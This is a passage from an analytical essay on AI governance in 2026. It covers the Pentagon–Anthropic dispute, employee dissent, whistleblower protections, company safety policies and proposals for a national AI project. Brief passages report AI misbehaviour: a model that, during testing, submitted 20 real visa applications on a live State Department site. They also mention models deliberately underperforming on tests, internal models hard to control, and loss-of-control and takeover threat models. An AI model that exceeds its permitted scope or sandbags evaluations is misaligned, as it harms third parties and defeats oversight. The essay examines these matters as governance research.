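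The June 2026 order also created a clearinghouse where officials and companies can share and fix software flaws that AI finds. The Congressional Research Service couldn't tell how the government would pay for it. A national security memorandum issued the same week told defence and intelligence agencies to help developers secure their data centres and models, possibly through joint testing and technical support. A state that steals a model also gets it without the developer's safeguards, so better security reduces one danger without slowing anyone much, and it also serves the mission, as the spare fuel tubes at Hanford did.

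That memorandum also required the AI systems that agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Five months earlier, Hegseth had told his department to accept imperfect alignment. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the two June documents as a turn towards caution, although he notes that both still state faster adoption of AI as a goal. The wording supports his reading, but the memorandum also directed agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Officials who must choose between the two instructions still have Hegseth's speed targets to meet.

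### China's version of the mission

China's leaders have made AI a national mission too. The State Council's 2017 plan described AI as a new focus of international competition and set a goal for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to use the "whole-nation system" for AI, a phrase that recalls the state effort behind China's first atomic bomb and satellite. In the same speech he warned of unprecedented risks and called for early warning and emergency response systems.

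Chinese plans differ mainly in their goal, focusing more on self-reliance and spreading AI through industry than on reaching AGI before the Americans. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely people and firms should use AI by 2027 and 2030. China also has a compulsory check that the United States lacks, since companies have had to carry out a security assessment and register public chatbots with the authorities since 2023. This shows that a government in a technology race can require approval before release. But much of the review concerns political content, so it doesn't show that a government will use this power to check for accident risks. Official speeches are also weak evidence of how much risk engineers in Chinese companies accept.

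### Did the language change decisions?

Some of the effort to make AI a national mission changed only the vocabulary. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The testing centre was then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Several of the Genesis projects announced nine days after the order still had "AI" in their titles.

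The clearest sign that race language affected a safety decision is Trump's cancellation of a signing event on 21 May, when he was due to sign an earlier version of the June order. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". He signed a new version 12 days later. According to Newsday, its 30-day review was shorter than some people in the industry had expected, but it was not immediately clear how much the two versions differed. Protecting the American lead was the stated reason for the delay, but a president can give a popular reason for a decision he made on other grounds. Whether that framing also weakened the review depends on what the May draft contained.

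Race language is a poor explanation for why the testers cannot block a release. The agreements of August 2024 did not give them that power either, and the administration that arranged those agreements spoke about AI safety far more often than its successor.

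## Risk decisions and dissent at AI companies that work with governments, 2024 to 2026

Hegseth could order his officials to accept imperfect AI, but he needed companies to supply it, and in February 2026 one company refused his terms.

Working with the government had already changed what that company, Anthropic, sold. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Defense Department has used a special version, Claude Gov. The commercial version has safeguards that detect harmful use as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Its terms of use also had fewer restrictions and allowed offensive cyber operations. The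 department tested each model itself before using it. Secrecy probably explains the weaker monitoring better than urgency does, since a military customer can hardly let a supplier read its prompts.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn officials told the company to drop all its restrictions and let the department use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

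From December to early March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might do, a claim the department could test. His argument about surveillance was largely about what a democracy should allow. He said that AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

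The department held that the law already limits what it may do and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Michael later wrote that Anthropic had wanted an "approval role" in operations. By his account, its leaders said at a 4 December meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If that is accurate, it is the department's best argument, because a commander can't wait for a company to respond. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that backed the government in court, argued that a company may decline military business but can't become embedded in military systems and still keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

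However, Anthropic's limits were much weaker than a veto. They existed only in the contract, and the company could object but had no authority to stop the department. It could not see how the department used Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods, to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

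Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave some agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

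| Government measure | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Struck down on 27 August |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Struck down on 27 August |
| Designation under a 2010 defence procurement law | Struck down on 27 August |
| Designation under a 2018 supply chain security law | Upheld on 25 September, with a request for rehearing pending |

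Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled on the first three. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it publicly and denied the company a fair process. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Michael. The department's rules called for the under secretary for intelligence, not Michael, to assess the risk. Michael tracked the schedule of the department's priority AI projects, and he was assessing a supplier that was resisting his own terms. Lin pointed out that on 4 March, two days after the date on his memorandum, he had told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

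The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the government on the remaining designation. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Anthropic cannot switch Claude off, but the worry has some basis because a model can refuse a request on its own. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But Claude Gov was made for national security users, and the department could look for such refusals in its tests.

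Wartime urgency directly influenced the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed one company's financial losses against having courts manage military technology "during an active military conflict".

The department can therefore exclude Claude from its own supply chain for now, but the wider bans have no effect. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling. Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major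 cases since 2018.

The case began well as a contractor's objection to its customer, with Michael and Amodei arguing about substance for almost three months. The government then imposed penalties that went far beyond buying from someone else. The courts disagree about whether it did so because Anthropic criticised it or because Anthropic refused its terms, but either reason would give a supplier considering a similar objection cause to worry.

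Officials framed the dispute in terms of the national mission. Trump wrote that Anthropic's selfishness was putting American lives at risk, and Hegseth promised to find "a better and more patriotic service". Amodei could argue that the limit on autonomous weapons also served the mission, since an unreliable weapon may kill the wrong people, including those on its own side. That argument was harder to make for the limit on surveillance, which protected the public from the government, Anthropic's customer.

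Other companies accepted broader terms. Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly agreed to "all lawful" use in classified systems shortly before the deadline. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order. That agreement also allowed all lawful purposes, although OpenAI said it ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The published limit on weapons applied only where law or department policy required human control, so a change in department policy could loosen it. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause in early March against intentional surveillance of Americans. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memorandum to his staff, though OpenAI had just won work that his company had lost.

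### Staff letters and resignations

Employees had objected to military work before this dispute. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed an internal letter asking the company to end its military contracts, as Time reported that August. The company did not end them, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. In a post explaining the change, Google's Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. Google used dominance framing to justify changing a published limit, though it also stood to gain military business.

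In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to hold to the same two limits as Anthropic. OpenAI signed its agreement anyway, and kept it after Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned on 7 March. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation.

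Staff had more influence in court. In March, OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. In San Francisco, 38 people working in AI argued in a brief that the government's measures would "chill open deliberation" about the technology's dangers. Lin cited their brief in finding that the measures would discourage speech. The brief is good evidence that some experts feared this, but the signers themselves were still speaking publicly.

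In the largest letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and they did not ask their own employers to stop. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that the signatories included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, also signed, so signing was hardly defiance of management.

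In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates said these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

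Because the sources are anonymous, it is hard to judge whether the two dozen people were describing a majority view or only that of their own circle. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety, which suggests the objectors saw money as the main pressure. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal did not make it safe and that it might hold back even at a cost.

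### What protects an employee who reports a danger

American AI employees' legal protection when they report risks depends on their job, what they report and whom they tell. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large frontier developers may not punish staff responsible for managing critical safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. These employees can report it to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Other staff rely mainly on general laws, which tend to protect reports of illegal conduct. Those laws may not protect someone who reports the training of a dangerous model, because that training may be legal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to protect such reports.

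Military contracts give a company's employees some added protection. A federal statute, section 4701 of title 10, forbids defence contractors to punish employees who report gross mismanagement of a contract, a breach of law related to it, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Employees can report to Congress, an inspector general or a responsible manager, among others, but the statute does not cover disclosures to journalists.

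Private secrecy agreements can discourage people from speaking up even where the law would protect them. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that April, refused to sign. OpenAI soon said it would release former employees from the promise. In June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which called for an end to such agreements and for anonymous ways to raise concerns. Federal rules do forbid companies from using contracts to stop people reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

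Security clearances restrict employees much more. Someone who learns of a danger from classified work may report it only to people authorised to hear it, such as an inspector general or the intelligence committees of Congress. Telling a newspaper can be a crime even if the danger is real. The protection for defence contractors' staff also excludes disclosures about intelligence agencies' activities, which fall under separate, narrower rules. The law forbids officials to revoke a clearance in retaliation, but courts have generally declined to review the merits of such revocations since a 1988 Supreme Court decision. An engineer who finds a fault while testing a model for the National Security Agency can therefore tell fewer people than one who finds the same fault in a commercial product. Rotblat faced a stricter version of this restriction when he left Los Alamos and could not tell his colleagues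 why.

### Competitor clauses and Anthropic's six-week delay

Several companies have safety rules that depend partly on what their rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI may now adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

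Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but allowed an emergency exception if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was advancing recklessly. A new version in February 2026 loosened the commitment much further. Kaplan told Time that it made little sense to keep unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". A reader's comment on *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a LessWrong post, quotes the new rule as requiring Anthropic, when it has a lead, to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead.

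The reasoning is that a company that stops alone may do little to reduce the danger if others continue. But the same rule requires the least of a company when the race is closest, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the most corner-cutting. Anthropic published the new policy on the day Amodei met Hegseth, but the timing doesn't show that military pressure caused the change. Hegseth was demanding an end to limits on how the department used Claude, not on how Anthropic developed it.

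In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

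The delay postpones danger by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its model puts the delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of only 2 to 3 days, or

2 ÷ 42 ≈ 5 per cent to 3 ÷ 42 ≈ 7 per cent

of the six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. He expects more from another of Amodei's measures, an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve its successors. If the company kept this up throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

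These figures are uncertain because they come from a model of the future, and they measure only how much time the delay gains. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the benefit could be larger than the estimate of 2 to 3 days implies. Anthropic also voluntarily gave up some of its lead. Its decision shows that a company in a race can put safety before its schedule, at least when the delay is weeks rather than years.

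### Competition, investors or the mission?

Commercial competition, investors' wish for growth and a national race with China can all push companies to move quickly, so it is hard to tell from a hurried decision alone what caused it. The documented reasons vary. Google cited geopolitical competition when it dropped its limit on weapons, Kaplan cited competitors in general, and the staff who spoke to Mills worried about profit. These statements are also imperfect evidence, because wanting democracies to lead sounds better as a reason than wanting a contract.

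The motives for caution are just as ambiguous. Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms although it expected the full measures to cost it billions of dollars in revenue, which seems to count against a commercial explanation. But Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that customers sometimes respond in the same way. Keeping the two limits may therefore have had commercial value, though the company could still have sincerely believed in them.

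Companies' responses to a binding limit on all American developers could help separate the causes. Such a limit would remove most of the fear of losing to a domestic rival but leave the fear of China, so companies driven mainly by competition at home should accept it, while those driven by dominance framing should still resist. Amodei's position suggests that both matter. He proposes that American law slow every frontier company, but he rejects a full pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". On this view, a company that slows down alone by even a few weeks risks falling behind domestic rivals, and American companies can slow down together only for as long as their lead over China allows. However, he has not yet had to live under such a law, and other executives may think differently.

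Dated internal records would be stronger evidence than public explanations. If managers shortened a safety test the week after an American competitor's release, but did nothing similar after an equally strong Chinese release, commercial rivalry would explain the decision better than national mission. Researchers could also compare a company's safety reviews before and after it signed a government contract, using companies without such contracts as a control. Comparing the same company's commercial and government products would be closer, because they share owners, investors and engineers. If reviewers got less time or waived more tests for the government version, investor pressure could not easily explain the difference. Secrecy might explain it, so the records would also need to show the reasons managers gave at the time of each decision.

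## Which past safeguards could work in AI partnerships

Most records of how AI companies and governments weigh risk are still secret, so anyone designing safeguards for their partnerships has to learn mainly from older programmes, whose files are largely open. The table compares seven safeguards from those programmes and lists the closest equivalent to each in AI in 2026.

| Safeguard | Who could stop work | Who paid | Criteria fixed beforehand? | How it fared under pressure | Nearest AI counterpart in 2026 |
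|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open technical argument (British radar, Los Alamos) | Only the managers and officers who listened | The project | No | Improved designs, but could not move deadlines or change how the bomb was used | Staff letters and companies' internal reporting channels |
| Engineering margins (Hanford's spare fuel tubes) | DuPont, which controlled the design | The government, which repaid DuPont's costs | Yes | Survived complaints about delay and rescued the reactor | Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research |
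| Fixed exposure limits (Hanford, Mayak) | Plant managers, who at Mayak needed Moscow's consent | The project | Yes, as a dose | Mostly held for Hanford's workers; average doses at Mayak reached three to four times the limit | Capability thresholds in companies' own safety policies |
| Independent safety offices (NASA) | In theory any employee, in practice nobody | NASA | Partly | Lost staff and influence after years without a fatal accident | The US testing centre |
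| Certification with audits (SUBSAFE) | Any of three Navy offices | The Navy | Yes | Slackened by the 1980s, but the Navy noticed before a certified submarine sank | The National Security Agency's (NSA) voluntary review |
| Outside regulators (FDA, NRC) | The regulator | Congress and industry fees | Yes, for the 2020 vaccines | The FDA kept its two-month rule for vaccines but was less careful with plasma | California's SB 53, which requires disclosure but not approval |
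| Legislative inquiry (Apollo fire, AEC) | Congress, by changing the law or the budget | Congress | No | Usually came after the harm, and NASA kept management problems from it | Congress's questions since August about why the testing centre stopped publishing |

The AI counterparts to these safeguards are weakest in their power to stop work. The FDA and the Navy's three offices could refuse to let work proceed, whereas the NSA reviews only what developers choose to show it. The US government did force Anthropic to withdraw models in June, but it acted after their release and without published criteria.

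California's law doesn't require permission either. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as relying on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and on government bodies to check what they disclose. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The law should give later legislators better evidence, but a company can still disclose a serious risk and release the model anyway.

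### How AI differs from the earlier programmes

Hatz found that scholars often criticise nuclear models for AI because software is intangible, changes quickly and comes mostly from private companies. She replies that learning why an old policy would fail is useful in itself. Five differences matter most for the safeguards in the table.

**There is no agreed measure of a safe model.** Radiation staff at Hanford could read a dose from a film badge and compare it with the limit, but nobody can do that for an AI model. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) found that only one leading company, xAI, had named the tests it would use to track dangerous capabilities, and even xAI had not decided which scores would trigger a response. Models may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, a problem that doesn't arise when inspecting a steel weld. The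 Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) concludes that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current testing.

Even honest tests reveal little about rare failures. By the same reasoning as for the small wartime radar studies, a model that passes 10,000 independent trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, or

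1,000,000 × 3 ÷ 10,000 = 300 failures a day

if people gave the model a million similar tasks daily.

This weakens fixed limits, certification and outside regulation, which all need something to measure, and engineering margins, which are distances from a known danger. But part of SUBSAFE would still transfer. The Navy demands proof that someone did the required work, and an AI reviewer could likewise demand signed records showing which tests a company ran, on which version, and every result. A criterion also doesn't have to be scientifically perfect. The FDA kept to its published rule of two months' follow-up, even though the rule was a judgement.

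Failures in an AI programme can spread beyond it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form during testing in May and August 2026. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised, so the harm was slight, but no one had intended the test to reach a live government website.

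Earlier programmes also hurt outsiders, most severely along the Techa. AI differs because people can make many copies of a model's weights, and no one can reliably recall the copies. Limits that protect a project's own workers do little about this. A legislative inquiry normally comes too late, and checks just before public release may too. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore require approval before and after pretraining, before the developers use the model themselves, and whenever they give it new permissions.

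Competition between companies within one national effort weakens safety margins and self-imposed limits. DuPont had no rival at Hanford, and its spare tubes cost it almost nothing, whereas an AI company that holds back a model may lose customers to a competitor. Some companies' policies explicitly let them adjust those limits when rivals go ahead. Competition also weakens open technical argument, because engineers can't freely discuss trade secrets with a competitor's staff.

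Competition weakens outside regulation less, since a regulator can apply the same rule to everyone, as the FDA did to vaccine companies that were competing hard. Competition can even make it easier for a reviewer to reject a model that fails a test, because the agency may be able to use another company's model instead, whereas NASA had no second Shuttle supplier.

**The government is both customer and reviewer.** *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported that, after the visa incident, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. The task force called this an obligation but specified no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). It then put Emil Michael,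 who tracks the schedule of the military's priority AI projects, in charge of designing the reporting process. A company with an embarrassing incident would have to report it through a process designed by an important customer's representative.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials from the civilian testing centre would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cyber advisers. A White House official cited coordination problems as the reason. Those problems may be real, but the move would also bring the testers closer to the people promoting the national mission.

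This combination of roles weakens safety offices and certification most. They can still work, as they do for the Navy, which both buys and certifies its submarines. But a wrongly certified submarine endangers the Navy's own sailors, whereas a faulty AI model may mainly hurt people outside the agency that approved it. Military buyers may also want the capabilities that the tests are meant to detect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that armed forces desire hazardous capabilities such as hacking. Some scholars in Hatz's review suggest that private auditors check governance and security while public bodies test the most dangerous capabilities. That would help only if the public body were not also the buyer.

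Apollo 8 launched once, but a company can update an AI model every few weeks, and a customer can connect the same model to new tools overnight, so a safety certificate soon goes out of date. SUBSAFE's requirement for new signatures after any repair inside its boundary would partly solve this problem. For AI, that boundary would have to include the model's instructions, tools and permissions as well as its weights.

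Reviewers would also need a rule for when to repeat the tests. Hastings-Woodhouse compared three companies' rules, all based on "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI repeated its tests at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. Over a 16-fold increase, OpenAI would therefore test four times, Anthropic twice and Google DeepMind once.

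Frequent releases also make long reviews unpopular. Trump cancelled the May signing to protect the American lead. The White House then cut the planned review from 90 days to 30, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the law firm Taft's summary of the June order. Dominance framing therefore probably shortened a safety review, although the review was voluntary.

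Continuous deployment makes safety easier in one respect, because engineers can often go back to last week's version of a model, whereas a rocket can't be recalled after launch. Monitoring after release, which revealed the rare harms of the Covid-19 vaccines, also suits AI. But Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude Gov, so the Defense Department would have to do that monitoring itself or let an outside body do it.

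### A worked example: a model that fails one test

Suppose a defence agency wants an AI agent to find and repair faults in its computer networks. Its written rule allows a model to bypass an access restriction in no more than 1 per cent of test runs. The newest frontier model does so in 4 of 200 runs, or 2 per cent. The developer expects to fix the problem in six weeks, but the agency wants the model now. These figures are invented.

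First, suppose that the reviewer works for the programme manager, who has promised a date. Four failures are few, so the reviewer can reasonably wonder whether the model was unlucky and order the test again. If the true rate is 2 per cent, an unchanged model still has a 24 per cent chance of passing, with two failures or fewer in 200 runs. If the reviewer allows up to three more attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

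1 − 0.76³ ≈ 0.56.

The model would more likely than not pass without any improvement, and the file would contain a genuine pass.

The reviewer could instead weigh the delay against the harm, using the inequality from the first section. In six weeks the agency would give the model 5,000 tasks. The fix should lower the failure rate from 2 to 0.2 per cent and so prevent 90 bypasses. If one bypass in 50 causes serious damage, costing $20 million each time, waiting would prevent an expected loss of

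90 × 1/50 × $20 million = $36 million.

Suppose three-quarters of this damage would fall on other organisations whose networks connect to the agency's. A reviewer responsible only for the programme would count only the remaining $9 million. If the delay would cost the agency $25 million, even an honest and careful reviewer with that remit would approve the model at once.

The decision could instead belong to an authority that does not answer to the programme manager and must sign before the agency can use the model. Because its remit covers everyone the model might harm, it would compare the same $25 million with the full $36 million and withhold its signature. It would also count every test run, including the four failures, and require new test tasks after the fix.

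It could also approve a narrower use, in which the model looks for faults in a copy of the agency's network that isn't connected to the real one, and human engineers make the repairs. If this cut the cost of the delay to $10 million, the agency would keep most of the benefit during the six weeks. An internal reviewer could propose the same compromise but would have less power to insist on it.

A separate authority would approve immediate use if it calculated that waiting would be worse, for example if an enemy were attacking the network and the delay would cost $50 million. The head of the department could have the power to overrule it in emergencies, in a signed and dated decision that expires after a few weeks. The authority could still wrongly refuse, and people might die as a result.

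In practice nobody would know the harm this precisely, so the outcome would depend heavily on who had the burden of proof. Before the Challenger launch, NASA's managers made the doubters prove that flying was unsafe. Under the separate authority, the programme would have to show that the model was safe enough. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board is closer to the internal reviewer than to the separate authority.

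An earlier warning would have made the choice easier. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a wide gap between the results that developers must report and those that require a pause. Such a gap would be an engineering margin like those DuPont built. If the agency had required a report at 0.5 per cent, everyone would have learned of the fault when an earlier version failed at 0.7 per cent, while there was still time to fix it.

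### Proposals for a national AI project

The most detailed proposal for a safe centralised project also comes from Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether the United States should have one. Her best argument for such a project is that it could set one threshold for pausing without fear that a less careful American company would overtake it. Under her proposal, Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the power to forbid further training or use. The technical staff would have to present evidence that the next step was safe, and major steps would need the agreement of a supermajority of the board. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run at once, but extending the stop would require approval from increasingly senior people. She also proposes a procedure for dissent modelled on the NRC's. Three reviewers, ideally from outside the objector's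 chain of command, would decide the case, and a representative could speak for an anonymous objector.

This design includes most of what the AEC's advisers and NASA's safety offices lacked. Its main difficulty, which she admits, is that developers can't yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so the board would probably have to order pauses. A project founded to win a race would be least willing to take that step. Qualified board members would also be scarce. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

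The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposed a centralised effort mainly to study AI's dangers. Companies could continue low-risk work freely, but they would have to train the riskiest models in secure government data centres cut off from outside networks. Officials would then discover what powerful models can do years before the market produced them. The obvious objection is that the government would create dangerous models sooner. The budget is also out of date. The proposal compared the Manhattan Project's cost, about $24 billion in 2023 money, with the at most $200 million spent to train GPT-4. The Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* puts OpenAI's planned spending for 2024 to 2029 at $115 billion, so $24 billion would no longer put the government years ahead.

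Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer Apollo to the Manhattan Project as a model. Both programmes cost about 0.4 per cent of the economy a year, so their argument is about organisation rather than spending. They want a public, civilian programme that spreads AI through schools, medicine and business and pays for safety research. Their strongest argument is that people trust and adopt technology when they understand its risks, and that a secret military project would frighten both the public and China, as secrecy and weapons damaged the reputation of nuclear power.

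However, Chessen and Martell's account of Apollo is too favourable. Apollo was itself a race with a deadline, and NASA was open about the Apollo 1 fire but not about its contractor's problems. They also don't describe a body with the power to stop their programme, and safety research can't replace one.

In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye argued for a programme modelled on the US Covid-19 vaccine effort. Private companies would keep building the models, while the government would define the goal, set benchmarks and tests, coordinate computing power and protect the companies from spies. This arrangement suits today's industry best, because nearly all the leading researchers already work for a few companies. It also lets companies compete under common requirements, which Warp Speed did well.

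But Laye leaves out the FDA. In his version, the government that wants the product also writes the test, and no separate regulator can reject a product that fails. His goal also differs from that of a vaccine programme, because he wants an AI researcher that can make ten years of progress in one year. Hendrycks and colleagues consider fully automated AI research one of the most likely ways to lose control of AI. A vaccine-style programme with a separate regulator and published criteria would be much safer than his version, though regulators would still have to agree on what to measure.

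The *Hamiltonian Journal*'s essay proposes a related consortium led by industry, with independent audits and a vote in Congress every five years on whether to continue. The essay calls the vote "the mechanism by which the coalition is periodically reaffirmed" and recommends spreading the benefits across many states and industries. The vote would be a weak safeguard, because members of Congress whose districts depended on the money would find it hard to end the project.

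The case against any national project is that it could fail in too many ways. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction by default, list seven challenges. The project would have to keep its lead, keep AI from terrorists, avoid war, overcome technical limits, keep control of its models, turn its lead into a decisive advantage and prevent its own leaders from seizing power. Even if it had a 90 per cent chance of meeting each challenge, and the chances were independent, it would meet all seven with a probability of only

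0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48.

That calculation is an illustration, since one success could make others easier. Barnett and Scher rate a national project's risks of loss of control, war and lasting tyranny as high. They rate its risk of misuse as low because the project could keep models secure. They prefer an international halt.

Hendrycks and colleagues instead object that satellites could easily spot a huge government AI facility, and that China would have every reason to sabotage it before it gave the United States lasting dominance. They also fear that rivalry would lead officials to accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control of AI, which they contrast with Compton's supposed limit of three in a million. The Compton story is doubtful, but their warning about rivalry doesn't depend on it.

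Both alternatives have serious problems. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on mutual threats of sabotage, which Barnett and Scher think carry a high risk of war. A halt requires rivals to stop too, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to cheat if nobody can check. As a partial remedy, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a separate team at a national laboratory to develop ways to verify limits on AI, such as using energy consumption to detect secret training. The team could work outside the secret project and with other countries, and the United States could start it before deciding whether to build AGI, regulate the companies or seek a halt.
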